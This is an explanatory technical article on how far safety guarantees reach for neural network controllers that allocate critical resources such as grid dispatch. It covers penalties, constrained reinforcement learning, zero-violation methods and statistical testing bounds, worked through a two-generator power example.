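# Safety guarantees for neural network controllers that allocate critical resources

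## What does a neural network controller decide, and what limits bind it?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into decisions. A thermostat is a simple controller that measures temperature and switches a boiler on or off. For larger systems, engineers have long written the rule by hand or had a computer work out each decision from equations. A neural network controller is instead a rule that a computer has fitted to data. Machine learning researchers also call such a rule a policy.

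Some neural network controllers allocate a resource that people depend on. Most of the measured evidence comes from electricity dispatch, which sets how much each power station produces over the next few minutes. The same problem arises in water supply, data-centre cooling, and wireless networks, where users compete for bandwidth and transmission power. One simulated water-supply task in *Gym4ReaL* (2025) is to run a town's pumps so that they meet demand without overflow.

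*Autoregressive Policy Optimization for Constrained Allocation Tasks* (Winkel, Strauß and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of the problem. At each time step, the controller divides a limited resource among several recipients. No share can be negative, and the shares must add up to the whole. Further conditions are linear inequalities, such as a cap on the computing work sent to certain servers. A condition that every decision must meet is called a limit, or constraint, and the amount by which a decision exceeds it is called the violation.

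### The dispatch problem

In a power grid, the task is to meet demand at the lowest cost while staying within the limits of the generators and lines. Engineers call this optimal power flow. According to *optimal power flow and formulation papers*, a series from the US energy regulator FERC, Carpentier first formulated the problem in 1962. Operators now solve some approximation of it once a year for planning, once a day for the next day's market, and as often as every five minutes to balance the grid in real time.

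The full version, AC optimal power flow, is hard because the power on a line depends on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of the angles between them. Operators therefore often use a linear approximation that goes by the slightly misleading name of DC optimal power flow (the grid still runs on alternating current). Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, list its assumptions: every voltage has its nominal size, the angle differences across lines are small, and line resistance is negligible. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, write the problem like this:

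$$\min_{p_g,\,\theta}\; c^{T} p_g \qquad (1)$$

$$M_g\, p_g - M_d\, p_d = B_{\text{bus}}\,\theta \qquad (2)$$

$$p_{\text{line}}^{\min} \le B_{\text{line}}\,\theta \le p_{\text{line}}^{\max} \qquad (3)$$

$$p_g^{\min} \le p_g \le p_g^{\max} \qquad (4)$$

The demands $p_d$ are the input, and the generator outputs $p_g$ are the decision. Line (1) is the total cost, which is the sum of each generator's output times its price $c$. Line (2) requires power to balance at every bus, a point where lines, generators and consumers meet. The power generated at a bus, minus the power consumed there, must equal the power that flows away along the lines. The matrices $M_g$ and $M_d$ record which bus each generator and consumer is connected to. Power flows from a higher voltage angle $\theta$ to a lower one in proportion to the difference, and the $B$ matrices hold the proportions. Line (3) caps the flow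 on each line in both directions, and line (4) keeps each generator between its smallest and largest output.

ERCOT's *Beyond the Snapshot* (2025), a white paper from the grid operator for most of Texas, points out that the DC approximation generally ignores the power that lines lose as heat and can miss voltages that are too high or too low. ERCOT therefore follows its own linear calculation with a nonlinear check. Likewise, a proof that a controller respects (2) to (4) applies only to the DC model, and someone still has to show that the real grid is close enough to that model.

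### Two generators and one line

A very small grid can show most of what can go wrong. A cheap generator produces power at 20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and reaches consumers through a line that can carry up to 60 megawatts (MW). An expensive generator, at 50 per MWh, is next to the consumers, whose demand $d$ ranges from 40 to 120 MW. Both generators are large enough that their maximum outputs never matter.

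The cheap generator produces $p_1$ and the expensive one produces $p_2$. All of the cheap generator's output must travel down the line, so (3) becomes $p_1 \le 60$, and the balance (2) becomes $p_1 + p_2 = d$. Neither output can be negative. The best plan takes as much as possible from the cheap generator, $p_1 = \min(d, 60)$, and the rest from the expensive one. At a demand of 100 MW, the cost is 60×20 + 40×50 = 3,200 an hour. Power engineers often write the line limit as 0.6 per unit (pu), meaning 0.6 of a reference value, here 100 MW.

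If a controller instead sends 63 MW down the line, it exceeds the limit by 3 MW and the bill falls to 3,110. If it sends 57 MW, the plan is allowed, but the bill is 3,290. The cheapest allowed plan lies exactly on the limit, so sending any more power would break it, and a comparison based only on cost would favor the controller that overloads the line. Liu and colleagues warn that on realistic test grids, too, a cost below the optimum does not by itself mean a better plan, because a plan that breaks the limits can be cheaper.

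### What the network computes

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds them up, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed function. The function in most of the work on dispatch is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise: $\max(z, 0)$. In the notation of Venzke and colleagues, the first layer computes

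$$z_1 = \max(W_1 p_d + b_1,\, 0),$$

each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it, and a last step $W_{K+1} z_K + b_{K+1}$ gives the generator outputs. Training means adjusting the weights $W$ and the constants $b$. The network leaves out one generator, whose output follows by subtraction so that supply equals demand. That generator can itself end up outside its limits if the others are wrong.

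In the two-generator example a pair of ReLU units is enough to write down the best plan exactly:

$$p_1 = \max(d, 0) - \max(d - 60,\, 0).$$

At $d$ = 40 this gives 40, and at $d$ = 100 it gives 100 − 40 = 60. The network has to learn the 60 from data, and if it learns 60.4 instead, the line carries too much whenever demand exceeds 60 MW.

Operators want such a formula mainly because evaluating it takes only a few matrix multiplications. ERCOT currently needs 15 to 20 minutes to study one future hour, or up to an hour when staff have to adjust the study by hand, so its next-day study usually covers only the forecast peak hour. Yet ERCOT's records show that the critical hour varies from month to month and even from day to day. Solvers also slow down when the grid is under strain. In *GridSFM*, Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that a standard solver took 24 seconds to solve AC optimal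 power flow on a Texas test grid at normal load, and 83 seconds after the load had grown by less than 10%. A neural network does its heavy computing beforehand, during training. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a plain network then made a DC decision in about half a millisecond. At that speed, an operator could study thousands of scenarios for the next day instead of one.

A neural network can speed up decisions while a conventional solver still makes them. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) separates end-to-end networks, which go straight from input to decision, from networks that help a solver, for example by identifying limits the solver can ignore. Bhan and colleagues likewise suggest using a network's answer directly for quick screening, but giving it to a solver as a starting point when the limits must hold exactly. The safety question matters most for end-to-end networks, because their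 decisions reach the equipment without passing through a solver.

### Imitation, reward and the feedback loop

The simplest way to train a dispatch network is to have it imitate an optimiser. A conventional solver works through thousands of demand patterns, and training then reduces the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the solver's. For each of their test grids, Liu and colleagues used 10,000 solved cases for training and another 1,000 for the final test. Engineers have also trained neural networks to reproduce the power settings that a slow iterative algorithm computes for wireless networks, as *Ten Years of Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (2026) recounts. Plain imitation does not include the limits in training, so the network meets them only as far as it copies a solver that did.

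Reinforcement learning trains a controller without solved cases. The controller tries decisions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score (the reward) for each. Training makes high-scoring decisions more likely. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built a set of such tasks with the grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz. Each run simulates a month in five-minute steps. The reward is a weighted sum of three terms: one for keeping the grid running, one for spare capacity on the lines, which turns negative under overload, and one for cost. The line limits therefore affect training, but only as one term in the reward.

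Either kind of network can answer a one-off question or act over and over in a feedback loop, where each decision changes the situation that the next one has to deal with. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the loop as

$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state of the system at step $k$, $u_k$ the decision, $w_k$ a disturbance from outside, and $f_k$ the behaviour of the physical system. Cooling works this way, since the heat a controller fails to remove now is still there a few minutes later. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe live trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane at two real facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. A production data centre has since saved 14–21% with reinforcement learning, according to *Digital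 Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

A control loop can fail even when each decision looks fine on its own. Suppose the expensive generator can raise its output by only 10 MW per step. At a demand of 60 MW, the controller takes everything from the cheap generator, which is allowed and costs least. Then demand jumps to 75 MW. The line can deliver only 60 MW and the expensive generator can reach only 10 MW, so supply falls 5 MW short whatever the controller does now. It should have kept the expensive generator running at 5 MW in the previous step.

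### Black boxes and model-free controllers

A black box is a system that people can judge only by its inputs and outputs, because its inner workings are hidden or too complex to reason about. With a neural network, the reason is usually complexity, since its owner can read every weight and still be unable to tell from them whether some demand pattern will overload a power line. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) call this black-box nature a fundamental barrier to using neural networks in safety-critical systems.

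In *Optimal Resource Allocation in Wireless Control Systems via Deep Policy Gradient*, Lima, Eisen and colleagues (2019) trained a network to divide transmission power among several machines that receive their commands by radio. The training was model-free, meaning that it used no equations for the machines or the radio channel and did not try to learn any. It used only the observed states, the decisions and the resulting costs.

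A network that imitates a solver is not model-free, since the solver used the grid's equations to produce the training examples, but it may be just as much a black box as a model-free controller. If the operator has equations for the grid, an analyst can use them to check either kind of network after training, even if they weren't used to train it. Without such equations, nobody can prove anything about a limit that depends on how the physical system responds.

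### Kinds of guarantee

"The controller respects the line limit" can mean any of three levels of safety that Brunke and colleagues distinguish. At the weakest level, the design only encourages the controller to stay within the limits, through a penalty or a cap on the expected total violation. At the middle level, the controller is guaranteed to meet each limit with at least a stated probability. At the strongest level, it meets every limit at every step.

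A controller for the two-generator grid might work perfectly except when demand is between 98 and 100 MW. In that band, its overload of the line rises from zero at 98 MW to 8 MW at 99 MW, then falls back to zero at 100 MW. If all demands between 40 and 120 MW are equally likely, the average violation is only 0.1 MW, the chance of any violation is 2.5%, and the worst violation is 8 MW. The average and the chance depend on how often each demand occurs, but the worst violation does not. On a hot evening when demand stays in that band half the time, the chance of a violation rises to 50%.

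That is the attraction of a worst-case guarantee, a proved bound on the violation for every input in a declared set of conditions, the input domain. Giraud and colleagues write the ideal form as

$$f_\theta(x) \in \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X},$$

where $f_\theta$ is the trained network, $\mathcal{X}$ the input domain (here all demands from 40 to 120 MW) and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of decisions that meet the limits. Where a network falls short of this, a proof that the overload never exceeds, say, 0.5 MW is still useful, because the operator can set the limit that much lower. Neither statement covers a demand of 125 MW.

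Equipment generally needs hard limits. ERCOT's planning software can produce a plan that exceeds a line limit, with a penalty in the objective, but the white paper says operators cannot relax the limit in real time. Marchesini and colleagues note that limits that hold at every instant describe power systems better, while limits on a running total are often easier to fit into reinforcement learning. Winkel and colleagues find that most research on constrained reinforcement learning deals with softer limits.

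Guarantees differ in how much time they cover as well as in strength. The probabilistic guarantee in Brunke and colleagues applies to each limit at each step, and a grid that dispatches every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If each step carried an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, about one day in four would contain at least one. Even a proof that covers every input may cover only a single decision, which is not enough for a controller that acts repeatedly, as the example of the generator that could not speed up in time shows. A guarantee for all time must also show that the controller never steers the system into a state with no allowed way out. Such proofs usually use an invariant set, which is a set of states from which some allowed decision always keeps the system inside the set.

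## Why does training against violations not rule them out?

A neural network can represent a safe rule, such as the exact ReLU formula for the two-generator example, but it is hard to know whether training has found one. Training evaluates the network only at the inputs used in training, and a network can score well on those and still violate the constraints at inputs between them.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, show that a network can be accurate on average but much less accurate at some inputs. They fitted a network to 1,000 samples of a wavy function with one input. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. They also proved a lower bound on the number of examples that any training method needs to be accurate at every input. For example, the true rule might itself be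 a ReLU network with 15 inputs, seven layers of at most 45 units, and weights of limited size. Reproducing it to within about a thousandth at every input would take more examples than there are atoms in the universe, even if the method could choose each example based on the earlier ones. Good average accuracy takes far fewer examples, since the number needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

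The bound applies to a method that must work for every network of that shape and uses no other information about the rule. Dispatch rules aren't arbitrary, and an engineer who knows that the answer has the form $\min(d, K)$ can read off $K = 60$ from one solved case with demand above 60 MW. A real grid may therefore be much easier to learn than the theorem suggests, but only if someone builds knowledge of the grid into the method.

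### Small errors at a limit

Whenever demand exceeds 60 MW, the cheapest allowed plan sends exactly 60 MW, the line's limit. Suppose a trained network sends 60 MW on average, with errors of only about 1 MW that are as often too high as too low. The squared-error score used in imitation penalizes both kinds of error equally, but every error on the high side overloads the line, so the network breaks the limit about half the time. More training data may shrink the overloads, but it won't make them less frequent as long as the errors stay symmetrical.

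A safety margin makes overloads rarer, but it rules them out only if it is at least as large as the network's worst error at any demand. For example, if the solver that supplies the training examples uses a limit of 58 MW instead of 60 MW, the network's target drops by 2 MW, at an extra cost of 60 an hour. If its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 MW, overloads still occur in about 2.3% of cases. Finding the worst error requires a proof about the trained network.

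### What a penalty buys

The other common approach is to penalise violations during training. Suppose the training objective adds a penalty of $\rho$ for every megawatt-hour over the line's limit. Each extra megawatt from the cheap generator saves 30 an hour. If $\rho$ is below 30, the saving exceeds the penalty, so the best plan sends all the power down the line. If $\rho$ is above 30, a perfect optimiser stops at exactly 60 MW.

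A trained network is not a perfect optimiser. Suppose its output scatters around the level it aims for, and training can move that level but can't reduce the scatter. Raising the level by 1 MW saves 30 in every case and costs $\rho$ only in the cases that end up above 60 MW. The two effects balance when

$$P(\text{overload}) = \frac{30}{\rho}.$$

The line is overloaded in half of cases with a charge of 60, in 10% with a charge of 300, and in 1% with a charge of 3,000. No finite charge reduces this to zero. Higher charges also make power more expensive. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 MW, the network has to aim 2.3 MW below the line's limit to reach 1%, which costs 70 an hour. These figures are averages over the training cases, so a demand pattern that training never sampled adds nothing to the penalty, however badly the network handles it.

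Penalties do have a real theory behind them. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, let a controller keep count of the harm it has done so far in a run. If the total exceeds a budget $B$, the run loses $\lambda$ times that total in reward. They proved that the best policy for this penalised problem exceeds the budget with a probability of at most

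$$\frac{\Psi^* - \bar\Psi}{\lambda B},$$

where $\Psi^*$ is the best reward available without any limit and $\bar\Psi$ is the best available if no run may ever exceed the budget. If ignoring the limit is worth 3 units of reward, the budget is 10 and $\lambda$ is 30, the chance is at most 1%. An infinite penalty brings it to zero. These results hold for the exact optimum of the penalised problem, though, and ordinary neural network training doesn't guarantee finding that optimum.

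A cruder penalty, which applies at a fixed rate to the limited quantity whether or not it is over the limit, can fail even with a perfect optimiser. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should stop using such penalties for non-negotiable requirements, though they don't object to penalties on the excess alone. In the two-generator grid, the penalty would apply to every megawatt-hour sent down the line. At a demand of 100 MW, any penalty below 30 makes 100 MW the optimal flow, and any penalty above 30 makes it zero. At exactly 30, all flows are equally good, so no penalty rate singles out 60 MW.

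Their own example is worse, because the right answer isn't even among the ties. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \tfrac12$, and the solution is $x = \pi/6$. With a fixed weight $w$ on $\sin x$, the task becomes minimising $\cos x + w \sin x$. This sum is concave, meaning its curve bulges upward, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. Weights below 1 give $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit. Weights above 1 give $x = 0$, which meets the limit but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary. At a weight of 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives $\pi/6$.

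Ramirez and colleagues also raise an accountability problem. If an engineer raises a line limit from 60 to 65 MW, everyone can see that the requirement has changed. Lowering a penalty weight can relax the requirement just as much and still look like routine tuning.

### Limits on totals

Their alternative is to let the weight, now called a multiplier, adjust itself during training. If the limited quantity is $g$ and its limit is $\epsilon$, each round of training also applies the update

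$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(g - \epsilon)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the limit is broken and falls when there is room to spare. This is Lagrangian training, and with suitable damping it does find the solution $\pi/6$. It says nothing about inputs outside the training set, and the three authors themselves warn that a model can meet its constraints on the training data and break them on new data.

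In reinforcement learning, multipliers usually serve a problem called a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a feedback loop in which the current state and decision determine the chances of each next state, and every step earns a reward. The constrained version adds a cost $C$ for undesirable events and a budget $b$. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the requirement on a policy $\pi$ as

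$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1})\Big] \le b,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the ways a run can go and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

This limits only the expected total overload. For example, over a day of 288 dispatch steps with no discounting, a limit of 28.8 MW allows a controller to overload the line by 0.1 MW at every step, which would barely affect the line, or by 28.8 MW in a single step. It also allows an overload of 57.6 MW in one step every second day, which still averages 28.8 MW a day.

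Setting the budget to zero closes this gap in theory. Costs are never negative, so their expected total can be zero only if the chance of a violation is zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use a zero budget in *SB-TRPO* and prove that an idealised form of their training method converges to zero cost if the problem has a finite number of states and decisions and a zero-cost policy exists. They then test a practical approximation of the method and ten existing methods, all with a budget of zero, on simulated robots that must move about without touching hazards or exceeding speed limits.

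The controllers trained for 20 million steps. On the three easier tasks, their method completed 98% to 100% of runs without a violation. On the four harder ones, in which the robot had to reach a goal or push an object, the figure was 66% to 79%. No method got above 93% on any of those four, and the safest method on each earned a negative reward, so it avoided violations largely by failing to do the task. Wagner and colleagues advise adding safeguards when such a controller is put into use.

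Theorems for practical methods can leave just as much room. The method of Achiam and colleagues limits how far the policy may change in one update, and they proved that after an update the expected cost is at most

$$b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ limits the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice in any one state can cause. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound allows the total cost to exceed the budget by about 1,400. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so with these values the bound doesn't rule out any possible total.

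Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* why the last few violations are hard to eliminate. A typical cost signal is 1 after a dangerous decision and 0 otherwise, so a controller learns about a danger only by making a dangerous decision. As it becomes safer, it collects fewer examples of danger, and its estimate of which decisions are dangerous gets worse. If it stopped committing violations altogether, it would receive no signal to keep it from committing them again.

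### A requirement that no weighting can express

Some requirements cannot be enforced by any fixed combination of rewards, even with a perfect optimiser and unlimited data. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example of three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ an agent must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and should spend as much of the rest as possible at $R_0$.

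The solution is to toss a fair coin at every step, which leads to a third of the time in each place. Now try to obtain this behaviour from a reward of 1 for each step at $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for each step at $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step at $R_2$:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent earns most by returning to $R_0$ as often as it can, which is every second step. The other half of its time is too little to give $R_1$ and $R_2$ a third each.
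- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent earns most by staying at that place forever.
- If the larger weight is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the agent never needs to visit the place with the lower weight.
- If both weights are 1, every step earns the same and every policy is optimal, including the coin toss and including never visiting $R_2$.

This happens because a problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice every time it is in a given state. Such a policy always leaves $R_0$ in the same direction, so it can't share its time between $R_1$ and $R_2$. The example concerns shares of time, which matter when, for instance, several users take turns on a radio channel. It doesn't rule out penalizing any excess over a limit that applies at each instant, such as the one on the power line.

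Adjusting the multipliers during training doesn't solve the problem either. They keep oscillating around 1, and the policy changes with them, so training may stop on a bad policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multipliers after training. They train one network that takes the multipliers as extra inputs and learns the best policy for every setting of them. In operation, the multiplier for $R_1$ rises when the agent has recently spent less than a third of its time there and falls when it has spent more, so it tracks how much more time the agent needs to spend in $R_1$. In their simulation, the policy at $R_1$ kept switching between always leaving and always staying. Neither policy meets the requirements on its own, but the agent spent a third of the whole run there.

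Their theorem guarantees that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. It assumes that some policy beats every requirement by a fixed margin, that rewards are bounded, that the average reward over each period between updates is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run value, and that the network has learned the best policy for each setting of the multipliers. It does not limit how long $R_2$ may go unvisited. That would be a serious gap for a power line, because at a demand of 100 MW, a controller could achieve an average flow of 60 MW by sending 100 MW in three steps out of five and nothing in the other two.

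### What a known safe policy buys

Much stronger guarantees are possible if the learner starts with a policy known to be safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes a policy that stays strictly within the budget and whose expected cost is known. For the two-generator grid, this policy could be $p_1 = \min(d, 50)$, which always leaves 10 MW of room on the line.

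The algorithm first runs the safe policy and uses the recorded data to estimate the probability of each next state, the rewards and the costs. It adds an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulate. This allowance makes the reward estimates optimistic, so that the algorithm tries actions it hasn't tried much, and makes the cost estimates pessimistic. Once the data are good enough, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. With a probability as close to one as the user chooses, every policy it runs meets the constraint.

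The guarantee is weaker if the learner knows that a strictly safe policy exists but not what it is. Total violation stays below a fixed number however long learning continues, but the early runs break the constraint. Runs below the budget also offset runs above it in this total. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes this cumulative violation from "hard" violation, in which safe runs don't cancel out unsafe ones.

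Later work covers broader settings but still needs a safe starting point. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) replaces the table of states with a linear approximation. Its algorithm still relies on a known safe policy, though it needs that policy only rarely as data accumulate. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the zero-violation result to several competing objectives and to limits on single steps. If a safe policy is known but its cost is not, the method estimates the cost cautiously and the guarantee still holds. If neither is known, this method too guarantees only a constant total violation.

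"Zero violation" in these papers means that the expected cost stays within its limit, so the actual cost can still exceed it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues limit the expected total cost of a run, while Li and colleagues limit the expected cost at a single step. For example, the controller from the first section overloads the line by up to 8 MW when demand is close to 99 MW, but its expected overload is 0.1 MW, so it would satisfy a single-step limit of 0.1 MW.

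The amount of data required is another obstacle. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a method that returns a zero-violation policy with high probability, but the number of learning runs grows with the inverse square of the slack in the constraints. Halving the slack quadruples the number of runs, so a tightly loaded grid would be the slowest to learn. The number of runs also grows in proportion to the number of states, and a grid with 15 consumers, each at one of ten demand levels, has $10^{15}$ states. For continuous systems, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) relies on other assumptions, including a known bound on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states.

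An engineer can vouch for $p_1 = \min(d, 50)$ because all the cheap generator's power travels down one line, and that line can carry 60 MW. This knowledge comes from the grid equation, which a model-free method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Attempts without a model

Without prior information, a deep reinforcement learning agent will probably break its constraints while exploring, according to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025). Several groups have nevertheless looked for methods that reach zero violation. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) presents the first such method that needs neither a model nor a simulator. The method keeps a deliberately high running estimate of the violation and becomes more cautious as the estimate grows. It guarantees zero cumulative violation once the number of runs is large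 enough, so later caution can offset earlier violations.

Ma and colleagues try to warn the controller before it does harm, using a number called a safety index. For a vehicle, the index rises as an obstacle gets nearer and as the gap closes faster. At every step the index must fall by a set amount or stay below zero. A network learns from experience how each decision changes the index, so the method needs no equations of motion. In four simulated navigation tasks, the trained controllers settled at zero violations, while standard methods set to allow none did not. In a driving simulation, a violation rate of about 0.5% remained, which the team attributes to other cars hitting a vehicle that had already stopped.

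The method still requires someone to design the index by hand, which means knowing that distance and closing speed are what matter. The proof assumes that the same decision in the same state always has the same result and that a safe decision is always available. It shows convergence only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The controllers also broke the constraint early in training.

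*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) proves that no policy can guarantee zero violation when the controller has no information about how the system drifts on its own and observes only the system's present state. For example, if a water tank is full to the brim and its gauge shows only the level, not how fast water is coming in, no drain setting is certain to be enough.

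A little extra information changes the answer. A reading from a moment earlier shows how fast the level is moving, and the controller can open the drain further until the level falls. Ray and colleagues' method does this for systems with many variables, however short the history of readings. The designer must supply a function that marks the boundary of the safe region, the directions in which each control pushes the system, and rough bounds on how strongly it pushes. Together, the controls must be strong enough and able to push the system in every direction. For equipment with limited strength, Ray and colleagues suggest starting the correction earlier, at a margin inside the boundary. The expensive generator that can add only 10 MW per step would need such a margin.

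## How much can testing show?

Engineers can test a trained network before they rely on it by sampling demand patterns, running the network on each one, and checking its decisions against the limits. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn et al., 2026) defines testing as checking a system's behaviour for selected inputs, and verification as proving the required property for all of them. Testing doesn't require access to the network's internals, but it leaves out nearly every input. If engineers choose the test inputs at random, they can still use statistics to bound how often the network fails on the rest.

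### What a clean record proves

Suppose the network breaks a limit in a fraction $q$ of conditions. If the engineers draw $N$ conditions independently, the chance that all $N$ decisions are clean is $(1-q)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-q)^N = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \approx \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If the true rate were above $3/N$, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

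A controller can pass 5,000 tests without a violation and still have a failure rate of 0.06%. If it acts every five minutes, it makes 105,120 decisions a year, so that rate would mean about 63 violations a year. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million tests without a violation. On a live grid, that many decisions would take 28 years. In simulation, a network that needs half a millisecond per decision can make them in 25 minutes, plus the time to check the results.

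Nuclear engineers have used the same arithmetic for software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. The system at the Sizewell B power station in England went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand emergencies, according to Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss a reactor test of the same size and calculate that 4,603 trials without a failure are enough for 99% confidence. They explain that this target was acceptable because the reactor had other defences, notably a simple backup system that used no software.

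They also warn against treating the bound as a forecast. To make a forecast, they treat the unknown failure rate as a random quantity and assume that, before testing, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $N$ clean trials, the chance that the next $n$ are also clean is then

$$\frac{N+1}{N+n+1}.$$

If every violation rate is treated as equally likely before testing, a controller that passes 5,000 tests without a violation has only a 4.5% chance of getting through a year of 105,120 decisions without one. An even chance requires about as many clean tests as there are decisions in the year. The starting assumption is pessimistic for a controller that has other evidence in its favour.

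### When some trials fail

If a test turns up a failure, the developers will fix the fault and ask to try again. Littlewood and Wright argue that repeating the same test can be too lenient. A system that fails once in a thousand trials passes the 4,603-trial test 1% of the time, so a developer who submits a hundred such systems has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Under their rule, the total number of trials required rises to 6,636 after one failure and 8,403 after two. The next test is therefore much longer than the original if the failure came on the first trial, and shorter if it came near the end.

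This rule counts clean trials from before the repair and ignores the possibility that the repair introduces a serious new fault. That may be reasonable when a programmer corrects a few lines of code, but retraining can change every weight in a network, so there is little reason to count the old network's clean trials in favour of the new one. The new test also needs fresh inputs, since the developers may have trained the network on the ones it failed.

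The general formula for a test with failures is the Clopper–Pearson bound. After $k$ failures in $N$ trials, the upper bound is the rate $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j} p^j (1-p)^{N-j} = \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer if the true rate is $p$. With $k=0$ it reduces to the clean-record formula. The bound is valid for any number of trials, as long as they are independent and share the same failure probability.

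*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests controllers that a vendor supplies as closed software. It counts a run as a failure if the controller exceeds its safety budget or doesn't complete its task, so a controller can't pass by doing nothing. Showing with 90% confidence that a controller fails at most 5% of the time takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 2,275 if 100 fail. One controller for a simulated car exceeded the budget in 3.0% of 10,000 runs and missed its goal in 1.6%. Altogether 4.6% of runs failed, but the upper bound on the failure rate was 5.1%, so the controller narrowly missed the 5% standard.

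Clopper–Pearson counts failures but ignores their size. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average of any quantity that always lies between two known values $a$ and $b$. With confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true average} \;\le\; \text{measured average} + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

In the two-generator example, demand never exceeds 120 MW, so the overload lies between 0 and 60 MW. After 10,000 trials without an overload, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average overload at 0.73 MW with 95% confidence. The clean-record formula gives a tighter bound. It bounds the chance of an overload at 0.03%, so even if every overload were the full 60 MW, the average would be 0.018 MW.

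Hoeffding's inequality is loose because it uses the full range of possible values and doesn't account for how little the results vary. In one test by GS and colleagues, a controller earned an average reward of 26.45 over 10,000 runs, but the inequality guaranteed only that the true average was above −273.54.

### Many limits at once

A large grid has many limits, and small failure rates add up. Suppose a grid has 1,000 limits and the controller breaks each one independently in one decision out of 100,000. The chance that a decision stays within all of them is $(1-10^{-5})^{1000}$, or about 99%. So about 1% of decisions break at least one limit, which is more than 1,000 decisions a year.

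Real overloads tend to happen together, because a hot evening strains many lines at once. This makes the share of bad decisions smaller than it would be if overloads were independent, but each bad decision breaks more limits. However the overloads are related, the share can't exceed the sum of the separate rates, which is 1% here.

The bound therefore depends on how engineers score the tests. If they count a trial as failed when the controller breaks any limit, 5,000 clean trials bound the rate of bad decisions at 0.06%, however many limits there are. If they instead calculate a separate 0.06% bound for each of the 1,000 limits and add them up, they get 60%, which is too high to be useful.

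### Tests that resemble operation

All these bounds assume that test conditions occur in the same proportions as in real use. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that the international safety standard IEC 61508 requires this for statistical testing, along with independent trials and a reliable way to detect failures.

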